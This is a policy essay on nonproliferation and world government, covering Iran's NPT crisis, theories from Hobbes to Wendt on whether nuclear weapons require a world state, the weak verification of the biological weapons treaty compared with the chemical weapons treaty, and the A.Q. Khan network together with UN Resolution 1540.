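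Iran has been a member since 1970 and says its programme is peaceful. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a long way towards breakout. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. At 60% enrichment there are two for every three, and at 90%, which is typical for weapons, there is one for every nine. Enriching natural uranium to 60% therefore removes more than 99% of the uranium-238 atoms that must be removed to reach 90%.

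Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025. They struck Natanz again in a second war in 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar* (2026) reports that by September 2026 inspectors had done no on-site checks for over six months and the IAEA could no longer track the uranium enriched to 60%. That month the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, and either can veto any penalty in the Council.

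Iranian lawmakers have introduced a bill to leave the NPT. They argue that accepting inspections brought Iran no security and helped its enemies pick targets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). In November the foreign ministry said that Iran had not decided to leave and would meet its obligations while it remained a member. The final decision rests with the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

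The lawmakers describe Iran as a country that kept its promises and suffered anyway. The IAEA's board disagrees, having found that Iran broke its safeguards obligations. But other governments may worry about the same thing, and it would weaken their restraint. Suppose a country that obeys the treaty still has a chance a of an attack that costs it L. Restraint then holds only if

p > (G + aL)/(G + L).

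If G equals L, inspections need a 50% chance of detecting cheating to deter it when obedient countries are safe, and a 70% chance when obedient countries have a 40% chance of being attacked. If a country is certain to be attacked whether or not it cheats, no inspection system can deter it from cheating.

Bombing can lengthen a breakout by destroying equipment. In Iran it also led to the loss of inspections, so outsiders know less about where the uranium is and how soon they would have to act. It is still uncertain whether the strikes have delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely.

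### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt conclusions by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without adopting any. The hardest dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already removed from the draft their concerns about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START.

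This was the third review conference in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies. The 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even though they cannot ignore them. The members' obligations do not depend on an agreed document, and the IAEA still inspects in other countries. The more serious test will be whether Iran leaves the treaty and, if it does, whether its neighbours stay.

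Inspections and alliances give most countries enough reason not to acquire nuclear weapons, so keeping those countries non-nuclear does not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign. Complete nuclear disarmament probably meets the first two conditions, because a hidden bomb is most valuable when nobody else has one and no partial enforcer can safely coerce a great power. It meets the third only if a sovereign could take over the existing arsenals without starting a nuclear war.

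## The argument that nuclear weapons make a world state necessary

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but deterrence and inspections only make nuclear war less likely. Some scholars believe that if several countries keep these weapons, one will eventually use them, so only a world state could end the danger for good. Their argument builds on an older argument about why people need governments.

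### From people to states

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagined people living without government. Even a weak person can kill a strong one, so nobody is safe, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". People escape this "state of nature" by submitting to a sovereign. States have no ruler above them either, so by the same reasoning they should submit to one. Scholars call this step from people to states the domestic analogy.

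Hobbes himself did not take that step. He compared rulers to gladiators ready to fight each other, but he thought their readiness to fight protected their subjects' work. A farmer whose king is on bad terms with the neighbours can still expect to harvest his crop, whereas in the state of nature someone would probably steal it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes also thought leagues between states could be useful while they lasted, even with no power above them.

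Hedley Bull, the English school theorist, added other reasons to Hobbes's. A country can survive losing a battle or even a province, whereas a single blow can kill a person. States are also much less equal than people. Luxembourg cannot threaten the United States as a weak person can threaten a strong one, so the strongest states have little reason to submit to anybody. The English school also holds that states can form a society without a government. *Why a World State Is Unnecessary* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2018) traces this last idea to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought a universal empire would do more harm than good.

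### How the bomb revived the analogy

Nuclear missiles weaken Bull's first two objections because they can destroy a country in an afternoon, and a small state with a few dozen warheads can destroy a superpower's largest cities. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Wendt draws on, compares states before 1945 to billiard balls and states today to eggs. He argues that states have to grow as weapons become more destructive. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and build larger countries, and missiles might similarly make today's countries too small to protect their people.

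A weakness of the comparison with artillery is that kings could use cannon to conquer lords, but nobody can conquer a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If larger states are to form this time, the smaller ones will probably have to agree to it.

In 1957 Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international relations, told a US Senate subcommittee that complete disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government", because without one countries could hide weapons and everyone would know they could. By 1960, according to Craig, he had concluded that the danger of nuclear war made a world state necessary. But he did not campaign for one, because the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had to help create something stronger than itself. He saw only two ways around this: the United States could disarm alone and leave the world to its rival, or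 the West could conquer the Soviet Union. He rejected both and recommended negotiation and arms control until the two sides had settled their contest for power.

The Cold War has since ended, and the two countries kept their weapons. This is consistent with Morgenthau's view, since he claimed only that a political settlement was necessary for disarmament.

Craig makes the argument more general. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, and even a few hidden ones could decide a war, so a government will give up its own only if it is certain that every other government has done the same. This is why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946. Craig thinks that only a world state with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could provide this certainty. A world government that left some countries with their weapons could not make those countries obey. In one of Craig's examples, Russia keeps its missiles and invades the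 Baltic states, and the world government has to accept the invasion or go to war.

A world state's inspectors could miss a hidden bomb too, but the state could punish the culprit without facing a rival great power. It would still have its own nuclear weapons, so it would partly rely on deterrence, though against a much weaker opponent.

### Small risks over a long time

People who want a world state often accept that deterrence usually works, but they worry about how long it would have to keep working. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who wrote that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", which he said was roughly from now until the death of the sun.

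If the chance of nuclear war in any year is p, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

On these figures, cutting the yearly risk by nine-tenths makes the next century much safer. But if the risk never falls to zero, nuclear war still becomes almost certain eventually.

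This holds only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling. Suppose it starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value every year, as countries improve their warning systems and settle their disputes. The chance that a nuclear war ever happens is then about 18%. The yearly risk never reaches zero, but it shrinks fast enough to keep the total from rising above that. The yearly risk could also rise, for example if more countries acquired the bomb.

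Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war. Two or more countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without one. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been only 2%, so 5% is probably too high. But the chance would have been 46% at a yearly risk of 1% and 93% at 0.1%. Someone who initially thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, but the higher one remains plausible. The calculation also treats every nuclear war alike, although a war with thousands of warheads might threaten humanity and a war with two would not.

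### Why Wendt thinks a world state will come anyway

Wendt makes a separate claim, that a world state is inevitable, but he does not think fear of the bomb is enough to produce one. He accepts the philosopher Gregory Kavka's point that a country cannot expect to survive a nuclear war it starts. States are therefore less desperate than people in the state of nature and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

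Wendt adds another motive, the desire for recognition. To recognise people, in his sense, is to accept that they have rights and that you need a reason to harm them. The idea comes from the philosopher Hegel, who thought a master could never be satisfied with the respect of a slave, because respect is worth having only from someone you respect. Wendt argues that people and nations that lack recognition will eventually fight for it. Meanwhile, countries that distrust each other keep inventing better weapons, so these fights become more destructive. Wendt expects the two pressures to push the world through five stages.

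| Stage | How states treat each other | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | States exhaust each other, or conquered peoples rebel |
| Society of states | As rivals that may fight limited wars but not conquer each other | People still die in these wars, which become more costly |
| World society | As neighbours that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim if a state turns aggressive |
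| Collective security | As allies that defend any member under attack | A state can leave and rearm |
| World state | As members of one state, which can enforce their rights | Wendt expects it to be stable |

The world can slip back a stage, but Wendt expects it to recover and advance further. He guessed in 2003 that a world state would emerge within 100 years, although he said his theory did not depend on the date.

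Wendt calls the step from collective security to a world state the hardest part of his argument, because countries at that stage already defend each other and it isn't obvious what more they would want. He answers that recognition is insecure while the other side can withdraw it. A country that has promised not to attack its neighbour, but has kept the right to change its mind, has not fully accepted that the neighbour has rights. Great powers have the least to gain from giving up the right to change their minds, but Wendt thinks they will do so once small states and groups such as al-Qaeda have weapons that can hurt them. However, great powers might just as easily respond with more surveillance, sanctions and missile defences.

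Wendt sees a long trend towards fewer political units, citing an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. Today there are about 200 states. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Wendt counts this as support too, because he argues that nations need recognition before they will willingly join a larger political unit. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it within our lifetimes.

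The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt left too little room for human choice. Wendt was well known for arguing that "anarchy is what states make of it", and if that is true, states should be able to keep it. Wendt's 2003 article had already answered in part that people choose how and how quickly they reach a world state, and remain responsible for what they do along the way. But on his theory they still cannot choose a different outcome, which was Shannon's objection.

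Even if Wendt is right, a world state could arrive too late to prevent nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, there would be about a 10% chance of one during the century he allows for a world state to form.

### Deterrence and mutual restraint as alternatives

Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that wars between sovereign states occur because there is nothing to stop them. By 1981 he thought nuclear weapons did stop them, because leaders who might start an ordinary war in the hope of winning would not risk their survival in a nuclear one. E-International Relations quotes him in 2009 calling them "the best peace-keeping weapons the world has ever known".

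Waltz's view can make sense even if deterrence fails one day. Suppose nuclear weapons prevent one war a century as deadly as the Second World War, which killed more than 50 million people. If the chance of nuclear war in that century were 10%, the weapons would save lives on average as long as a nuclear war killed fewer than about 500 million. If the chance were 63%, the number of deaths would have to be below about 80 million. A war between the largest nuclear powers could kill far more people than either figure. Supporters of a world state hope to prevent both nuclear war and large conventional wars.

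The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed Waltz's view that peace would survive the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought the military organisations of new nuclear states would probably make mistakes that led to accidents or failures of deterrence. The number of possible conflicts also rises quickly, from 36 pairs of states with nine nuclear powers to 190 with twenty. If each pair had a 0.01% chance of a nuclear war every year, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 30% with nine states and 85% with twenty. The risk varies greatly between real pairs, and Britain and France are very unlikely to fight each other, but each new nuclear state with a nuclear-armed enemy adds to the danger.

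Deudney accepts that states can't be secure under anarchy once nuclear weapons exist, but he proposes that they bind each other through shared institutions, arms control and divided powers, rather than submit to a world state that rules from above. The founders of the United States tried to do something similar. Governments often use foreign threats to justify taxes, conscription and censorship. A government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, so Deudney thinks it could stay small and free.

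Craig answers that Deudney's system would need strong police powers, because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. He also expects the United States would end up running it, so Russia and China would reject it as they would a Pax Americana. His point about hidden weapons weakens the hope that a government without foreign enemies would stay free, because the possibility of a secret bomb could justify searches and surveillance forever.

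### Whether a world state would end war

A region that wanted to leave a world state might fight for independence. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, examines four ways that supporters of global institutions have proposed to deal with secession.

James Yunker proposes a world federation whose members could keep their own nuclear weapons and leave peacefully. This would avoid a war over secession, but it would leave the nuclear danger unchanged.

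Amitai Etzioni argues that the right to live matters more than national sovereignty, so his proposed Global Safety Authority could use lethal force to disarm a country. But he exempts Russia and the United States for practical reasons. Pavković adds that using force could itself set off a nuclear exchange, even if it was morally justified.

Jonathan Schell wanted countries to abolish their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them quickly. If one country broke the agreement, the others would rearm too, so it would gain no advantage. Pavković objects that a country about to lose an ordinary war might rearm anyway, because it would rather risk nuclear retaliation than accept occupation.

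Wendt would treat secession as a crime. He thinks people would have little reason to leave a state that fully recognised their nation. Pavković replies that people who share an identity can still come to disagree deeply, for example about whether to keep dying patients alive on machines. If one side stopped paying its taxes and the world state sent in troops, the dispute could become an armed secession even though nobody had a national grievance at the start.

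Korab-Karpowicz doubts that a world state could hold together. He relies on Morgenthau and on the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who argued that people obey a government mainly because they belong to a community that accepts its laws as just. The American states could unite because their people already shared a language and much else. Morgenthau feared that without a similar world community, a world state would be "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". Korab-Karpowicz quotes the 1956 edition of Morgenthau's book, which predates the change of mind that Craig describes. But the two positions are compatible, since a world state could be both necessary for safety and impossible to sustain.

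Morgenthau cited figures showing that 28% of the 278 wars between 1480 and 1941 were civil wars, so national governments do not abolish war inside their borders. The figures can't be used to estimate how many wars a world state would prevent, though, because every war under a world state would count as a civil war, even one between what are now India and Pakistan.

Whether the rebels would have nuclear weapons matters more. A civil war fought with rifles and artillery can kill millions, but it could not destroy most of the world's cities in a day. But if the world state kept its nuclear weapons at bases on several continents, a mutiny could divide them between two sides. If it kept them all in one place, a coup there could let a few officers threaten the whole world. Dismantling them would remove both dangers but make a hidden bomb more valuable.

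Korab-Karpowicz concludes that a world state is not necessary, inevitable or desirable, at least at present. He would rather strengthen the society of states through the United Nations, because he thinks a society of states protects variety and progress better than a single state could. His proposal may be a good way to live with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't answer Craig's claim that several independent arsenals will eventually lead to war.

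### The danger of the route

A world state could make nuclear war less likely once it existed, but still be a bad idea if creating it might start such a war. Craig recognises this difficulty, since the great powers' nuclear weapons may help keep the present order stable.

Some proposed routes to a world government are dangerous. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that the only way to get one was to wage war on the Soviet Union. Less directly, the United States could build weapons good enough to disarm its rivals and then invite them to submit, but the rivals would have a reason to strike before the weapons were ready. Craig instead wants shared fear to lead the great powers to compromise before a nuclear war, because afterwards it would be too late.

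The trade-off can be written down. Suppose that founding a world state carries a one-time risk t of nuclear war, and that the yearly risk then changes from p to w. Over n years, the world state is safer if

(1 − t)(1 − w)ⁿ > (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives the highest founding risk that would be worth taking over a century.

| Yearly risk now | Yearly risk under a world state | Highest founding risk worth taking |
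|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 63% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

Someone who believes the yearly risk is 1% could therefore justify a plan that was more likely than not to start a nuclear war. The evidence can barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%, which is a strong reason to be wary of such plans. The formula also leaves out tyranny, and it treats a war tomorrow as no worse than a war 99 years from now.

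The world could also wait to found a world state. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, waiting 20 years adds about a 2% chance of nuclear war, so waiting would be safer if better relations lowered the founding risk from 10% to 5% in that time. At 1% a year, the same wait would add an 18% chance of war and would not be worth it. The political theorist Luis Cabrera, to whom Pavković is responding, worries most about a world state built in a hurry, because it could provoke widespread secession and then repress it. Kant, as Korab-Karpowicz reads him, thought a world union could come only after long moral and political growth. Their case for patience is sound if the present risk of war is low, but much weaker if it is high.

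Reducing the risk of nuclear war does not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign, because deterrence gives countries a reason to keep treaties that make war less likely. Ending the risk permanently probably meets the first two conditions, since great powers will not disarm on trust and nobody can safely force them to. It meets the third only if they could agree to form a world state and keep it from splitting into nuclear-armed sides.

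## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors and a ban without

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up nuclear weapons without proof that the other had done the same, but in 1972 both signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has almost no means of checking compliance. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 similarly bans poisons as weapons, but it also set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

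### Four officials and five hundred

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | about 500 |
| Yearly budget | about $2 million | about €80 million |
| Routine inspections | none | weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Inspections on demand | none | allowed, but never used |

Members of the CWC had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. Companies that handle certain chemicals report to their governments, and the OPCW inspects some of their plants every year. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The host cannot refuse, though it may cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. No member has ever demanded a challenge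 inspection, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the country that asked and might lead the other to demand one in return.

A BWC member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running military biological laboratories, and only China voted with it. Members are also supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, but nobody has the job of checking these reports. CBW Events (2025), which covers the treaty's meetings, counted 113 reports in 2024, so about 40% of members didn't submit one.

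### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and they worked out where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

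Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Russia agreed to further visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s, and it has never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories.

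Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. Visits can therefore reassure a rival even if they rarely detect cheating.

### Why biology is harder to verify

Under both treaties, whether something is illegal depends mainly on its purpose. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that this rule, the general purpose criterion, forbids everything relevant to the treaty unless a country holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that suit that purpose. The rule covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, but it requires inspectors to judge intentions. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts now think true verification may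 be impossible, because the same equipment can make treatments and weapons.

Chemical inspectors have an easier job because an arsenal big enough for a war weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, fills bunkers and takes years to destroy. A biological programme can keep a small sample and grow more later, so counting the stock proves little. A laboratory could also get rid of the evidence well within the 108 hours the CWC allows.

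False alarms are another problem. Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories and plants that could make biological weapons, and one of them does. If inspectors identify a weapons site 90% of the time but wrongly suspect 5% of innocent sites, they will suspect about 500 innocent sites and probably the guilty one. The chance that each suspected site is guilty is about 0.2%.

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, which denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 it admitted to a weapons programme. In 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but found none after invading. Inspectors did better when they could follow purchases and question staff for years, but Iraq accepted them only because it had lost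 a war and was under sanctions.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In the early 1990s BWC members asked experts to assess 21 ways of checking compliance. The experts concluded that no single method would be enough but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001.

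American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and might create false confidence. Its supporters replied that it didn't have to prove that any government was complying. A cheating government would have to lie consistently in its declarations year after year, or leave a site out and risk a defector revealing it. This would probably have made cheating harder and riskier, though the Soviet Union had kept up a cover story for longer than most governments would need to.

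The United States also worried that visitors might learn drug companies' secrets or expose weaknesses in its defences against biological attack. The draft let the host country limit what visitors saw, much as the CWC does, but tighter limits would make a visit weaker evidence of compliance. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a germ bomb, without live germs, to study the threat. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but it shows why other countries wanted to send visitors, as well as why the government didn't want them.

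Third, the United States objected that the protocol would weaken export controls, since some developing countries hoped to use it to challenge limits on selling them biological equipment. Defenders of the draft said it left export decisions to each government.

The talks required consensus, so the other countries could not continue without the United States. CBW Events (2025) notes that several delegates wanted to continue and could have done so under a different rule.

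### What chemical inspectors could and could not do

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the CWC, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Both missed the treaty's deadlines by years, but Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and inspectors verified the destruction. This is a large achievement, although it covers only the weapons that governments chose to declare.

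Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission shipped them out by mid-2014, during a civil war. But the government had kept some of its nerve agent. It also dropped chlorine, which has so many ordinary uses that no country could ban it. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for a nerve gas attack in 2017 that killed more than 80 people, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

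In 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to give the organisation the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. BWC members decide by consensus, so Russia could have blocked such a decision there. The OPCW later blamed Syria for several more attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this brought down the government or forced it to reveal its whole chemical weapons programme. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, far more than he had declared. Even so, no attack after the one on Ghouta killed nearly as many people, probably in part because Syria had lost 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

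The OPCW had less effect on Russia. Less than six months after it certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. OPCW laboratories confirmed the agent's identity, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In Ukraine, the OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the front line, which the treaty allows police to use but bans as a weapon of war. The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent that was used in the First World War, which Russia denies. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 vote, but it remains in the treaty.

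### Why most states abstain anyway

Little stops countries from building biological weapons, and one reason more have not done so is that the weapons are not much use in war. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes them as unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons, since infected soldiers can go on fighting until they fall ill. A contagious disease can also spread back to the attacker's own people. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The United States had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones, but poorer countries might have found biological weapons a cheap way to threaten it.

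The BWC may therefore resemble the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur, which mostly required countries to do what they were already doing. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty more credit for limiting the spread of these weapons, and the ban may have strengthened the stigma by making them illegal for every member. But stigma didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons, which are also illegal and widely hated, when its government was fighting for survival. The Soviet Union built a huge biological programme although it had thousands of nuclear warheads, so some governments evidently saw more value in biological weapons than Nixon did.

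A country might also build biological weapons because it suspects a rival of doing so. Suppose that lacking a secret programme when a rival has one is ten times as bad for a country as running one. The country would then do better to start a programme once it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to have one. The US State Department's 2025 arms control report raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, and about work by China's military, according to The Washington Times (2025). Without inspectors, those countries have no good way to clear themselves. NTI worries that rivalry over AI could increase such suspicion, because leaders who distrust a rival in one area tend to suspect it in others.

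Experts disagree about whether AI will make biological weapons more attractive. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that AI makes the weapons easier to design but does not remove the difficulty of using them or the reasons not to. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) says that AI "fundamentally transforms" the threat because it shortens work that once took years of expertise. Lewis's argument is the stronger one so far for large states. The Soviet Union could already make these weapons half a century ago, so making them was never the main obstacle. But his argument assumes that the weapons will stay unpredictable. A government that could limit a disease to its enemies, or that expected nobody to trace an attack, would lose one of its main reasons for restraint. A treaty without inspectors would then be much weaker,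 because the more a government gains by cheating, the more likely detection has to be to deter it, as with nuclear weapons.

### An AI verification system

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was surprising after 24 years of American reluctance. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the verification problem but thought that other countries should use the opening to get the United States involved.

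Little has come of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the government published no plan. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He said AI might eventually support verification too, but gave no plan for it. The treaty's annual meeting, due to begin that day, could not proceed because Russia blocked the agenda.

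AI could still reduce false alarms. In the example with 10,000 sites, if software comparing purchases, publications and declarations wrongly suspected 0.1% of innocent sites instead of 5%, it would list about eleven suspects, probably including the guilty site. That is few enough for inspectors to visit, but the BWC has no inspectors.

BWC members have been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty in a working group since 2022. In February 2026 they broadly agreed that a review conference in 2027 should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted to limit that discussion to the bans on having weapons, while other members also wanted it to cover the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that countries remain divided over export controls, which they also disputed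 in 2001.

By the end of August's session, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events, but no country is bound by any part of the text until all of them accept the whole. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections recently, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the session succeeds, members will get a body to advise them on new science and another to help poorer countries, but they will still have no inspectors.

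Biological weapons do not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign as long as most states see little use for them. Chemical weapons do not meet it either, because the CWC has removed most of the danger of large-scale attacks. If biological weapons became useful in war, they could meet the first two conditions, because a great power could hide a programme and nobody could safely punish it. On the third condition, a sovereign could stop national armies from running programmes as large as the Soviet one, but its inspectors would still struggle to tell a small weapons laboratory from a peaceful one.

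## Treaties that make states police private actors

Governments wrote the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons mainly to restrain one another, but private businesses can also spread weapons. A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, ran a network that sold nuclear equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya until 2003. To stop such a network, each government has to police the companies, ports and banks in its territory. A government may sincerely promise to do this but be unable to.

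### What Khan sold

Khan's earlier customers mostly got second-hand Pakistani centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the number of parts at around a million. The network also supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and a bomb design.

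Khan spread the work across several countries. A Malaysian factory called SCOPE agreed to make 14 kinds of aluminium component, up to about 15% of the parts the network wanted, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and electronics from European parts and shipped them to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents that state who will use the goods. The network repackaged them there for Libya. The trade came to light on 4 October 2003, when the authorities seized the freighter *BBC China* in the Italian port of Taranto with five containers of centrifuge parts from Malaysia (Mishra 2006). Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

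Some of this was legal where it happened. Malaysia had no export controls that covered the parts, and its police brought no charges against SCOPE, which said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no general right to look around Khan's laboratory. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, points out that the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment plant since the 1970s. The weaknesses in the export control system were newer suppliers outside it and members that enforced its rules badly, and Khan bought from both.

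### Resolution 1540, clause by clause

Less than seven months after the seizure, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1540* (2004). It defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Its first three paragraphs contain the main duties.

| Paragraph | What every state must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-state actors that try to get, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
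| 2 | Pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and against helping or financing them |
| 3(a) | Account for sensitive materials and secure them in production, use, storage and transport |
| 3(b) | Protect them physically |
| 3(c) | Police the border against smuggling and illegal brokering |
| 3(d) | Control exports, transit and re-export, check end users, and punish violations |

Khan's customers were governments, so the first two paragraphs, which mainly concern terrorists, fit his business poorly. Paragraph 3(d) covers it well, because it would have required Malaysia to have a law on exporting centrifuge parts, Turkey to have a way of checking end-user certificates, and the authorities in Dubai to control goods in transit. Malaysia did not pass such a law until 2010.

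The remaining paragraphs are milder. The Council set up a committee to receive reports, invited richer states to help poorer ones, and left existing treaties and their inspectorates unchanged. The resolution requires national controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" but leaves the meaning of both words to each government. A government can therefore pass a good law, hire too few people to enforce it, and claim to have complied.

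### The Security Council as lawmaker

Unlike a treaty, Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including those that never agreed to its rules. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council order action against threats to peace. The Council had declared the spread of these weapons to be such a threat, so it could set binding rules, as Chatham House explains in a legal briefing. The resolution took effect much faster than a treaty such as the complete ban on nuclear tests, which is still not in force.

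Governments joining the UN had expected the Council to deal with particular wars and crises. But after the September 11 attacks in 2001, it ordered all states to outlaw the financing of terrorism, and Resolution 1540 was its second general law with no end date. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, states worried during the drafting about whether the Council was becoming a legislature. They also asked why the text did not mention disarmament, and whether it would make some states' possession of these weapons seem legitimate. India, which was not on the Council, warned against letting it make laws for everyone. Pakistan, an elected member, raised similar objections but voted in favour.

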